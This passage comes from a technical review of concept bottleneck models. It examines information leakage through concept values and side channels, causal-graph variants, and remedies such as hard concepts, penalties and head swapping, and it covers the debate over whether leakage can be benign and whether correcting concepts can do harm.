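and the last two terms are the same for every label. Suppose annotators score "green back" at 0.7 for one species and 0.1 for another, and green light adds 0.3 to either score. If half the photographs of each species have green light, the averages are 0.85 and 0.25. The difference is still 0.6, as it should be. But if only the second species appears in green light, the averages are 0.7 and 0.4, and half the difference disappears.

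The method therefore assumes that the confounder is independent of the label. This is doubtful for birds, because species differ in habitat and so in the backgrounds of their photographs. It also assumes that the confounder's effect on the concept scores is additive and that the label causes the concepts. A disease does cause its symptoms, but a concept such as smoking is a cause of the disease. Even where the assumptions hold, the method only improves the measurement of a concept and does not make a symptom such as a cough a cause of the disease.

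In synthetic data generated to match the graph, the ordinary method's bias did not shrink as the sample grew. Debiasing brought the estimates closer to the true concepts, and the estimates converged on the true concepts when the confounder and the label affected the data in separate directions.

On CUB, top-five accuracy rose from 39.5% to 49.3%, and the correlation between the concepts predicted from the image and those predicted from the label rose from 0.406 to 0.508. Neither result is strong evidence that the method removed confounding. With bird species as labels, $\hat{d}(y)$ is the average concept values for each species. Training on these averages raises the correlation directly and has the same drawbacks as the class-level concept labels discussed earlier.

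### Building a causal graph into the model

Bahadori and Heckerman leave the head unchanged, so every concept still feeds directly into the label. De Felice and colleagues instead arrange the concepts and the label in a causal graph. Experts can supply the graph, or an automated procedure can build it in two stages.

First, an algorithm called Greedy Equivalence Search looks for the graph that best fits the concept labels. The data often cannot determine an arrow's direction, because "A causes B" and "B causes A" can fit the same observations equally well. The algorithm leaves such connections undirected. A language model then receives relevant passages from web pages and scientific abstracts and classifies each connection as running one way, running the other way or not causal. The procedure uses the most frequent of the model's ten answers.

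De Felice and colleagues tested this on five networks with known arrows. The table shows the number of wrong or missing arrows. The count treats the standard bottleneck as having an arrow from every concept to the label.

| Network | True arrows | Standard bottleneck | Data only | Data and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell proteins) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
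| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped most on the Sachs network, but the documents supplied for it appear to have included the paper that the network came from. An unfamiliar domain would be a harder test.

To make a prediction, an encoder computes a vector for each variable from the input. The model predicts variables with no causes in the graph directly from their vectors. It predicts every other variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes:

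$$V_i = \sum_{j \in \text{causes of } i} \theta_{ij} V_j$$

A small network computes the weights $\theta_{ij}$ from the vector for variable $i$, so the weights vary by input. In the Asia network, smoking affects bronchitis and lung cancer, and both contribute to shortness of breath. Correcting "smoker" therefore updates the predictions for both diseases and then for shortness of breath, while correcting "bronchitis" updates shortness of breath but not smoking. The model uses only concepts that cause the label, directly or indirectly, so a model that predicts lung cancer would not use "cough".

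The causal model's accuracy was close to an ordinary network's, at 74.7% against 75.0% on celebrity faces and 58.1% against 60.3% on a modified version of CUB. When smoking and shortness of breath were the only concepts left in the Asia network, the causal model reached 70.8%, compared with 56.0% for a standard bottleneck with a linear head. The vectors evidently carried information that the missing concepts would have supplied. They act as a side channel, so the graph does not show everything the prediction depends on.

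Corrections improved predictions for the label and for concepts further along the graph. In a test with coloured digits, every odd digit was green in training and every even digit was green at test time. All the models learned to predict parity from colour. Correcting the digit itself raised the causal model's accuracy to about 90%, the largest improvement, because the language model had removed the arrow between colour and parity. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a weaker effect on celebrity faces, where accuracy hardly changed until more than five concepts had been corrected.

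To study fairness, De Felice and colleagues invented a hiring task in which "attractive" influences "qualified", and "qualified" influences "should be hired". When they fixed the value of "qualified", the effect of "attractive" on the hiring decision fell to 0.0% in the causal model, but rose from 12.3% to 21.9% in a standard bottleneck with a linear head. The effect in the causal model is zero by design, because no other path in the graph connects the two concepts. But the causal model still computes the weights for the hiring decision from the photograph, so the applicant's appearance could influence the decision through those weights.

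### What happens if the graph is wrong?

De Felice and colleagues randomly reversed, added or removed arrows in the model's graph. When they increased the share of altered arrows from 5% to 100%, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 70.2% on the Asia dataset and from 65.1% to 65.0% on Sachs. They regard this as robustness, and prove that the model can approximate any prediction function whatever its graph. This also means that label accuracy can't reveal a wrong graph.

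The predicted effects of interventions would still be wrong. If the arrow ran from cough to cancer, suppressing the cough would lower the predicted risk, just as it does in a standard bottleneck. *Use What You Know* (2026) found that networks trained to estimate causal effects also gave wrong estimates when the data could not determine an arrow's direction and the researchers supplied the wrong one. A readable graph makes such assumptions easier for an expert to challenge but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

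### When is prediction enough?

A doctor diagnosing cancer should use a patient's cough as evidence, whether the cough is a cause or an effect of the disease. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes the statistical reason. Once we know a variable's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, no other variable in the graph improves the prediction. Restricting a diagnostic model to causes would discard the symptoms. Likewise, we can recognise a crow from its markings without claiming that the markings made it a crow.

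The evidence is mixed on whether causal models predict better when conditions change, although they are often recommended for that purpose. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared predictors on 16 tasks with tabular data from several domains. On every task, predictors that used all available features were more accurate than those that used only causal features, both in the original domain and in new ones.

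Whether a concept causes the outcome matters most when new conditions alter the outcome's consequences, such as the symptoms of a disease. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) points out that a model that relies on symptoms is reliable only if nobody intervenes on them. Suppose the clinic gives everyone a suppressant that stops 90% of coughs. Almost 10% of patients without a cough now have cancer, but the model still predicts 5%. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) tested such a case with gene data, where experimenters had altered genes that predicted the target without causing it. Using only predictors whose relationship with the target stayed stable led to less severe errors than pooling all the data.

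Choosing a treatment always requires causal knowledge, because the doctor needs to know what the treatment would change. Suppose a model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die early, and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have helped. The patients die early, and the model still looks accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe this kind of harm in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023).

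Recourse, advising people how to obtain a better decision, also requires causal knowledge. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that the usual explanation, the smallest change in a person's features that would reverse the decision, describes the features the person needs but not how to get them. Suppose a bank requires income and savings to total 60, and an applicant has an income of 45 and savings of 5. If the features were independent, she would need 10 more in income. If each extra unit of income also adds a quarter of a unit to her savings, she needs only 8 more. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) adds that advice based on a wrong causal model can be inefficient or fail. A standard concept bottleneck has the same risk, because an intervention on one concept leaves all the others fixed.

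## Which design and training choices reduce leakage, and what do they cost?

A causal graph constrains how concepts combine, but the values passed along its arrows can still leak information. Some remedies limit what those values can carry. Others provide a separate path for information the concepts don't capture, or identify the predictions that depend on it.

### Passing only zeros and ones

Most leakage occurs through the exact value of a concept's probability, which hard concepts discard. Havasi and colleagues combine hard concepts with independent training, so the head is never trained on the encoder's outputs. To predict, the model samples 200 sets of zeros and ones from the encoder's probabilities and averages the head's outputs.

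Averaging over draws can make the final prediction depend on the exact probability, as it could in Park's latent-class model, but a head trained independently cannot learn to use that probability. In the worked example, the true concept is unrelated to the label, so a head trained on it gives each label a probability of one half whether $c$ is 0 or 1, and the average is also one half.

Hard models can also lose the relationships between concepts. If an encoder can't tell whether an animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 0.5, independent draws will produce both or neither half the time. Havasi and colleagues therefore use an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts one at a time, taking earlier draws into account. Once it has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero.

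They tested this on CUB and on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. For example, severely low blood pressure adds three points and a mild fever adds one. Both concept sets were complete. In the table, concept accuracy is the share of examples for which the model predicted every concept correctly.

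| Model | Hospital concepts | Hospital score | Bird concepts | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model predicted the concepts best, roughly matched the most accurate soft models on the labels, and did best after corrections. But the bird figures probably overstate the benefit of hard concepts. The independent soft model and the hard model both train their encoders on the same concept loss without the label, so leakage can't explain the 20-point gap in their concept accuracy. A more likely cause is that the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. The hard models also had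 a more flexible head.

Autoregressive training took about an hour on the hospital data and 4.6 hours on the bird data, compared with eight minutes and 53 minutes for the soft models. Corrections also need more computation, because the model inserts the expert's value into each set of draws and weights the set by how probable that value was, given the earlier draws. If an expert confirms "scales", sets that already contain "fur" get little weight.

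None of this helps when a concept is missing, because the head then has only what the named concepts provide.

### Averaging hard votes

Hard concepts also discard uncertainty that may be useful. Lockhart and colleagues try to keep it with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, but they leave it on at prediction time. They run the encoder repeatedly, round each output to 0 or 1, and pass the head the fraction of 1s. An input far from the decision surface gets the same rounded output in nearly every run, so the fraction no longer indicates how far away the input is.

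The table shows label accuracy on three of the tasks described earlier. The true concept does not help predict the label in the first two. In the third, uncertainty about the concept indicates the label.

| Task | Hard | Soft | Average of hard votes | Average of soft votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters | 50% | 86% | 50% | 84% |
| Digit parity without 3s and 4s | 51% | 67% | 50% | 65% |
| Ambiguous concept | 52% | 99.7% | 95% | 99% |

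Rounding each run's probabilities before averaging is essential, because averaging the unrounded probabilities leaks almost as much as a single soft prediction. Even averaged hard votes can reveal an input's position near the decision surface, where the runs disagree. The method needs several runs per prediction, and Lockhart and colleagues tested it only on small networks, using artificial data points and handwritten digits.

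### Penalising everything except the concept

The standard concept loss does not require a unit to exclude other information. Almudévar and colleagues add a term that does. Their encoder computes a value $f_j(x)$ for each concept and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The extra term pulls the value towards a target $t(c_j)$ that depends only on the true concept, 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent":

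$$L = L_y + \beta L_c + \gamma \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f_j(x) - t(c_j)\right)^2$$

In an ordinary joint model, the encoder can leak the label with almost no penalty by making the gap between its outputs small. The noise prevents this. Suppose the encoder separates two equally common labels with two values a distance $d$ apart, one on each side of the target. The average penalty is $\gamma d^2/8$. With this much noise, the head can get at most $d^2/8$ nats of information about the label from these values. If $\gamma$ is at least 1, the penalty is therefore at least as large as the reduction in label loss from the leak, however small the gap.

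The term also lets a developer correct a concept to "present" by setting its score to 3, instead of having to pick a percentile of past scores.

In the table, "withheld information" measures how much the units reveal about withheld factors relevant to the label, beyond what the true concepts reveal. It is expressed as a share of the uncertainty about those factors. Each cell gives results for the standard model, a weak penalty and a strong penalty, in that order.

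| Dataset | Withheld information | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-arm images (MPI3D) | 28% / 11% / 0% | 99.9% / 92.7% / 24.9% |
| Computer-generated scenes (Shapes3D) | 18% / 3% / 0% | 100% / 100% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 18.0% / 17.6% | 73.8% / 72.4% / 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% / 3.4% / 2.4% | 77.6% / 78.3% / 73.5% |

The strong penalty worked on the two controlled datasets, but it also removed all the accuracy that had come from leakage. The weak penalty is less effective than it looks. On Shapes3D, it left only 3% of the withheld information, but the model's accuracy was still 100%, compared with 30% for models restricted to hard concepts. The units must still have carried the label itself, which a measure of withheld factors can miss.

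On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed little leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult on varied images. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB. Weak and medium penalties gave the best results when people corrected some but not all of the concepts, except on AwA2, where all models responded about equally to corrections.

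Developers also have to choose $\gamma$ without knowing which factors are missing. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the oracle impurity score as a guide, since its rank correlation with the withheld information was between 0.66 and 0.90.

### Giving missing information its own path

If the concepts are incomplete, a side channel can carry the missing information, so training is less likely to encode it in the concept values. Havasi and colleagues add 20 unlabelled yes-or-no units $z$ for the hospital task and 100 for the birds. During training, the head receives the true concepts and values of $z$ sampled from the encoder, so the label loss shapes only the side channel.

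When the hard model was trained with only some of the concepts, the side channel raised its accuracy to about that of a leaking joint model, and corrections stayed effective. A small additional network can estimate $z$ from the concepts, which allows predictions without the side channel.

The same design provides a completeness score, the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain:

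$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

In the two-of-three task, two named concepts provide 0.5 bits about the label and the image provides the full 1 bit, so $C = 0.5$. On the birds, $C$ reached 1 while accuracy from true concepts was still rising. Havasi and colleagues explain that a concept such as belly colour can determine the species even when the belly is not visible in the photograph.

### When the side channel takes over

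The label loss does not depend on whether a prediction comes through the concepts or the side channel. An unrestricted side channel can therefore learn the whole task, including what the concepts already provide, leaving the concepts with little effect on the prediction.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) tests for this by replacing one path at a time. It gives the head the true concepts, then the concepts of a randomly chosen image, then a random side-channel value. It also compares three ways to keep the two paths apart: a penalty on the covariance between them, whitening (which makes all units uncorrelated), and a penalty on an estimate of their mutual information. The table shows species accuracy on CUB.

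| Side channel | No replacement | True concepts | Random concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Unrestricted | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

With an unrestricted side channel, the model still identified 75% of the birds when it received another bird's concepts. The usual test with true concepts would not have revealed this, because accuracy rose to 93%. The mutual information penalty worked best, probably because it also covers non-linear relationships. It lowered accuracy by three points on the birds and five on the knee x-rays, but on the x-rays it raised accuracy with true concepts from 78% to 94%. On the original, noisy bird annotations, the penalty made the model perform worse even with the recorded concepts,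 because it forced the head to rely on them.

Keeping the paths independent does not limit how much the head uses the side channel. In the worked example, the label $z$ is independent of $c$, so a side channel that carries $z$ passes any independence test and still determines every prediction.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) directly measures how much predictions rely on the side channel. Its Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input. With two equally common labels, unrelated predictions would agree half the time, so a score of 60% is weak evidence of independence. The paper gives a margin of error of two percentage points for a test on 1,000 images, but the inequality it cites gives about four.

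They also criticise the completeness score, which can be high even when a model relies on its side channel. Suppose the concepts determine the label and the side channel contains a copy of the label. The additional network can then reconstruct that copy from the concepts, so $C = 1$ even if the head ignores the concepts entirely.

Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS, sometimes even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. Debot and Marra therefore penalise the difference between predictions with and without the side channel. In a linear model that predicts whether a celebrity is young, the penalty reduced accuracy by 0.2 points and moved much of the weight from the side channel to concepts such as "grey hair".

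How much accuracy a model loses without the side channel depends on its head. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, models with flexible heads learned to do it without the side channel. Linear heads can't compute the answer from the digit concepts, so models with linear heads were accurate only when they relied on the side channel.

### Restricting the links

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* lets the designer specify which concepts may influence each other and each label, and removes all other connections. An optional side channel provides one extra number per class. Training switches the whole side channel off at random, so the head has to learn to use the concepts as well. (MixCEM, described earlier, drops its residuals for a similar reason.)

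The paper measures each path's share with Shapley values, which average the loss reduction from using a path alone and the further reduction from adding it to the other path. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the label loss by 0.6, the side channel alone by 0.5, and both together by 0.8. The concepts' contribution is $(0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45$ and the side channel's is $(0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35$. The concepts' share is 56%, just above the paper's minimum of 50%.

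One test used small pictures of clothing with eight concepts, such as "tops". The best possible accuracy from these concepts alone is 60%. Without restrictions on the links from concepts to labels, the model reached 90%, so it leaked heavily. With restrictions, it reached 57%, though concept errors could still hide a small leak. Adding the side channel raised accuracy to 92%, about the same as an unrestricted network.

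The model requires someone who knows which links to allow. On CUB, it was about one percentage point less accurate than a standard bottleneck and took 2.5 times as long to train. The autoregressive model took 14 times as long as the standard bottleneck.

Switching the side channel off more often during training increased the concepts' share. But with incomplete concept sets, the model stayed highly accurate even when the side channel was off almost every time. So the method discourages unnecessary use of the side channel but doesn't limit its use when the concepts are insufficient. Debot and Marra found that it improved SIS less than their own penalty did.

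### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Marconato and colleagues built GlanceNets to reject inputs that lie outside the concepts a model has learned. The network encodes an image into concept units and additional units and reconstructs the image from both, but the head uses only the concept units. The model rejects an image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original, or if the image's internal representation is too far from the typical representation of every known class. They set the limits to accept 95% of the training images, so the model will also reject some images like those it was trained on.

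The experiment with a model trained only on 4s and 5s measured leakage as $2\,|\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ and gave every rejected image a random label. Leakage fell from 28% for a standard bottleneck to 2%, and the model rejected about 85% of the other digits. Without the rejection step, leakage returned to about 30%, so the concept units were no cleaner than before; the model just didn't use them for the images it rejected. Rejection can't help when leakage occurs on the same kind of images as in training.

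*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), by the same researchers, also lists two drawbacks of GlanceNets: they match their units to the factors that generate the images, which may differ from the concepts people use, and they still need a moderate number of concept labels.

### Locating leaks with a decision tree

Ragkousis and Parbhoo instead show which predictions depend on leakage. They first train a decision tree on the true concepts. Each leaf holds examples that the hard concept values can't usefully separate any further. They then try to split each leaf using the soft values of the concepts that led to it. A successful split must use information that the hard values lack, and the drop in label uncertainty estimates the leakage in bits.

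On CUB with 45 of the 112 concepts, one leaf contained both red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. The method separated them by whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" was above 0.7. A user can see this rule and decide whether to accept it.

In a task with three digits and concepts such as length and thickness, 3 of the 15 leaves leaked when the encoder was trained without the label, and 6 leaked after joint training. In one leaf, leakage raised accuracy from 45% to 58% after training without the label (0.23 bits) and to 81% after joint training (0.97 bits).

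Confining leakage to a few leaves lowers accuracy. On the reduced CUB task, the method reached 47.4%, compared with 55.6% for a tree that could use soft values throughout and 46.5% for the hard tree. Large trees are also hard to read.

### Swapping heads between models

Joint training can produce a private code, a way of using the concept values that only one encoder and its head share. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) expose such codes by training several models separately and pairing each encoder with another model's head. If the concepts have their intended meanings, the swap should make little difference.

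They used drawings of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes, and varied the concept weight $\lambda$. The table shows joint models.

| $\lambda$ | Own head | Another model's head | Correct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 52% |

One method discourages the encoder from learning codes that only its own head can read. It trains one encoder with five heads at once and hides a random 20% of the concept values from each head. At $\lambda = 0.1$, accuracy with another model's head rose from 26% to 49%, but concept accuracy rose only to 62%. A model that always answered "absent" would score 60%, because every drawing has exactly four of the ten properties. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 solved the problem without this method.

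On CUB with $\lambda = 1$, swapping heads lowered the standard joint model's score by only half a point. This is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems, because all the encoders started from the same pretrained network and may leak in similar ways. If they do, a head can still use the leaked information after the swap.

Comparing encoders can reveal unreliable concepts. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five encoders gave the concept "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model misidentified the bird.

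### The methods compared

| Method | What it stops | What it lets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, independent training | Codes in the exact concept value | Information in concept errors, which the head has not learned to use | Accuracy when concepts are missing |
| Autoregressive encoder | The same, while keeping relationships between concepts | The same | Much longer training, slower corrections |
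| Averaged hard votes | Most information about distance from the decision surface | Uncertainty, and position near the surface | Several runs per prediction |
| Penalty on extra information | Content unrelated to the concept | Much of it on varied images or with a weak penalty | Accuracy gained from leakage, tuning |
| Unrestricted side channel | Some of the incentive to leak through concepts | Anything in the input | Predictions may ignore the concepts |
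| Mutual information penalty | Copies of concepts in the side channel | Information independent of the concepts | Up to five points of accuracy |
| SIS penalty | Unnecessary use of the side channel | Side-channel information that improves accuracy enough | Accuracy with incomplete concepts or a simple head |
| Restricted links, side channel dropped at random | Influence through forbidden links | Codes within permitted links, side-channel information | Expert knowledge, longer training |
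| GlanceNets | Predictions on unfamiliar inputs | Leakage on familiar inputs | Rejected inputs, concept labels |
| Tree-based inspection | Leakage outside the marked leaves | Visible leakage inside them | Accuracy, large trees |
| Several heads per encoder | Some codes private to one head | Codes that work for every head | Extra heads, little gain when $\lambda$ is high |

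## Is leakage always harmful?

Most remedies for leakage reduce accuracy when the concept set is incomplete, so developers need to know what harm the remedies prevent. Leakage makes corrections unpredictable, as when a doctor corrects the tumour grade and also erases a hint that the cancer has spread. It also makes explanations partial. Two patients with the same displayed findings can get different recommendations, with no concept to explain the difference. Makonnen and colleagues describe this as a loss of transparency. Leakage can also hide failures, because developers have no reason to look for a missing concept if the model makes up for it.

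In a position paper at the ICML machine learning conference in July 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be harmful but argues that it doesn't have to be. The paper argues that models with incomplete concept sets need some leakage, and that suitable training can make it benign. Disagreement is strongest over concept embedding models, which leak heavily but respond well to corrections.

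### Are concept embedding models interpretable?

A concept embedding model displays probabilities but passes vectors to its head. Raising the concept weight $\lambda$ does not keep extra information out of those vectors, and Parisini and colleagues report substantial leakage whatever settings the developer chooses.

They conclude that the interpretability of these models is seriously in doubt. In their view, the models favour accuracy at the expense of interpretability, although the models' inventors had claimed to escape this trade-off. In the 2026 journal version, Parisini and colleagues present these models as a case study and describe their leakage about the label as "present by design".

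Concept embedding models respond well to corrections, but this doesn't show that their leakage is harmless. Parisini and colleagues consider this response the only robust indicator of interpretability in a standard bottleneck, but they reject it as a measure for concept embedding models. The design of these models suggests a reason, since leaked information survives a correction. Training also replaces a random share of the concepts, usually 25%, with their true values, which teaches the head to use corrections. Accuracy can therefore rise after a correction even if the prediction still depends heavily on information outside the named concepts.

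Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that these models leak, and even uses one as an example of a highly leaky model. The disagreement is about whether the leakage makes them uninterpretable.

### Why an accurate model may need leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument starts from the premises that concept sets are usually incomplete and that a large loss of accuracy is unacceptable, even in exchange for interpretability, which the paper supports with user studies in which people put accuracy first. The missing information therefore needs some way to reach the head. Otherwise, Espinosa Zarlenga argues, concept-based models may be unsuitable for most realistic tasks. The last premise is that this information need not interfere with corrections, provided the model stores it separately from the part that a correction changes.

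The evidence on incomplete concept sets supports the first premise, but whether the second holds depends on how the model is used. A bank that must justify each refusal may prefer a less accurate model whose reasons are all visible, and a clinic can send doubtful cases to a doctor. Developers can also sometimes add the missing concepts instead of letting the information leak.

### What makes leakage benign?

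The definition divides the representation of each concept, $\hat{C}_i$, into two parts. A correction changes the first part, $\bar{C}_i$, and leaves the second, $R_i$, alone. Let $R$ stand for all the second parts together, and let the subscript $-i$ mean "all concepts except $i$". Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Sufficiency:} \quad I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:} \quad I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

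Sufficiency means that $R$ contains all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the true concepts. Localisation means that the information a concept adds about the label is in the part that a correction changes.

In the earlier example of four equally common bird species, one for each combination of a named concept $c$ and an unnamed property $z$, the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. If $R$ contains exactly $z$, it provides that bit, so the model meets the sufficiency condition. The model also meets the localisation condition, because the concept unit provides the other bit. If $R$ contains copies of both $c$ and $z$, it is still sufficient, but the concept unit adds no information to $R$. The head could then ignore the concept unit, in which case correcting the unit would have no effect.

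The localisation formula can also reject a well-designed model. In the two-of-three task, suppose the two named units are perfect and a free unit contains exactly the third property. The first concept then adds 0.5 bits of information about the label once the other two values are known, but the right-hand side of the formula leaves out the third property and comes to only 0.31 bits. The two sides differ because the amount of information one concept adds depends on which others are known, even though no information is stored in the wrong unit.

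The definition excludes the leaks in the earlier worked examples, because when a concept is a single probability, correcting it also erases the leaked information. Benign leakage therefore requires vector representations or a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga counts information in a side channel as leakage, while narrower definitions cover only what a concept's own representation contains, so part of the dispute is about what counts as leakage. Havasi and colleagues, who set out to remove leakage, also add a side channel when concepts are missing.

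Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that the two conditions don't guarantee that a model will respond well to corrections. A hybrid model can keep its named and free units cleanly separated, but after ordinary joint training its head may rely on the free units and hardly respond to corrected concepts.

### Training on fully corrected concepts

The proposed remedy is an intervention loss, which is the label loss after every concept has received its true value:

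$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the encoder's output with all concepts corrected. Training adds this loss, weighted by $\lambda_{\text{int}}$, to the usual joint loss.

The intervention loss encourages sufficiency. If a correction changes only the concept part and the head is flexible enough, the lowest cross-entropy the head can reach is

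$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C)$$

The data fix the first term on the right, so the encoder can lower the loss only by raising the second term, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. With the four species, the loss is at least 1 bit if $R$ is empty and can reach 0 if $R$ contains $z$.

The loss can also reach 0 if $R$ contains copies of both $c$ and $z$, so it does not enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the simplicity bias of neural networks enforces it instead. The head receives the true concepts during this part of training, so using them is simpler than having the encoder store the same information elsewhere.

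Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the intervention loss but no concept loss. During training, the true values of 22 bird concepts replaced the outputs of 22 of its units. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units' own outputs came to predict the matching concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. This is some evidence that the concepts were localised in those units, but it doesn't show that the other units contained no copies of them.

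### Twenty-two concepts and 500 free units

The main experiment used the CUB bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. With this incomplete set, corrections did not help several leaky models, including a joint logit model, a hybrid model with 500 free units, and a concept embedding model trained without random corrections. Adding the intervention loss to training made all of them respond better to corrections. For the concept embedding model, this increased training time by about 10%.

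Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the hybrid model, trained with the intervention loss, with an independently trained bottleneck that had only the 22 concepts. The hybrid model was far more accurate (73.3% against 47.6%), but the two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. After several corrections, the hybrid model was also more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected, which suggests that it used information beyond the concepts.

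Both heads were linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their weights. For each species, the test counts how many of the five units with the largest weights in one head are also in the top five in the other.

| Compared with an independent model | Shared units in the top five |
|---|---|
| Independent model with another random seed | 4.45 |
| Hybrid model with the intervention loss | 4.31 |
| Hybrid model without it | 2.01 |

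Five units drawn at random from the hybrid model's 522 would overlap with the independent model's top five by only about 0.05 units on average. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid model uses concepts much as the independent model does, and asks why only the independent model should count as interpretable.

The overlap is good evidence that the free units did not displace the named concepts at the top of the ranking. The overlap was much lower without the intervention loss, which suggests that the loss was responsible. But the overlap is a poor measure of how much of the prediction comes from the concepts. Suppose that, for one species, five concepts have a weight of 2 each and 500 free units have a weight of 0.1 each. If every unit ranges from 0 to 1, the five concepts can change the species' score by at most 10, while the free units can change it by 50. The free units in this model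 are not limited to that range, so a small weight can still have a large effect.

Because the weights and concept scores are similar, the accuracy gap is also harder to explain through the concepts. Most of the extra 26 points probably comes from the free units, whose contents have no names, though the hybrid head may also cope better with concept errors because the independent head learned only from true values. For many correctly identified birds, a reader would therefore see concepts that could not have produced the right answer on their own. Zabounidis and colleagues' test, which gives the head another bird's concepts or side-channel values, would measure how much the head depends on the free units more directly than the overlap does.

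Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concept set is incomplete. An incomplete concept set can't fully explain the bird's species, but the independent model's 22 concept values do fully determine its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong, so a reader can recompute it. A reader can't recompute the hybrid model's prediction from its named concepts alone.

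### Can a correct intervention do harm?

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author, showed that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. They define intervention harm as the increase in average label loss when a set of concepts $S$ receives its true values and the side channel stays the same:

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the average loss after the correction and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ the average loss before it.

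They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as we like. The proof uses a model with one named concept $c$ and one unnamed property $u$, which are independent fair coin tosses. The label is $y = c + bu$, so with $b = 10$ it can be 0, 1, 10 or 11.

The encoder gets $c$ wrong with probability $p$, say 1%. The side channel stores 0 if $u$ equals the *predicted* concept and 1 if it differs, rather than storing $u$ itself. The head recovers $u$ by comparing this value with the concept it receives. The table shows the case where $c = 1$ and $u = 0$, so the true label is 1, but the encoder predicts that the concept is absent.

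| | Concept received | Side channel | Inferred $u$ | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

Correcting the concept makes the head decode the side channel incorrectly, which raises the squared error from 1 to 100. Averaged over all cases, the loss rises from $p = 0.01$ to $b^2 p = 1$. The side channel falls short of exact sufficiency by only 0.08 bits out of 1. Rarer concept errors shrink this shortfall, and a larger $b$ keeps the harm as large as desired.

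The harm can be arbitrarily large only if the labels have an unlimited range. In this construction, it is always less than $4p$ times the variance of the label, or 4% of the variance here. The correction makes the errors larger but leaves the share of wrong predictions at 1%. A side channel that stored $u$ would avoid the problem and bring the intervention loss to zero, so training with that loss would favour it. The theorem shows that the two conditions guarantee nothing when a model meets them only approximately, but it doesn't show that trained models develop codes like this one.

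### Correcting some concepts but not others

A more practical problem is that experts rarely check every concept. The intervention loss trains the model for the case in which all concepts are correct, but not for cases in which experts have corrected only some of them.

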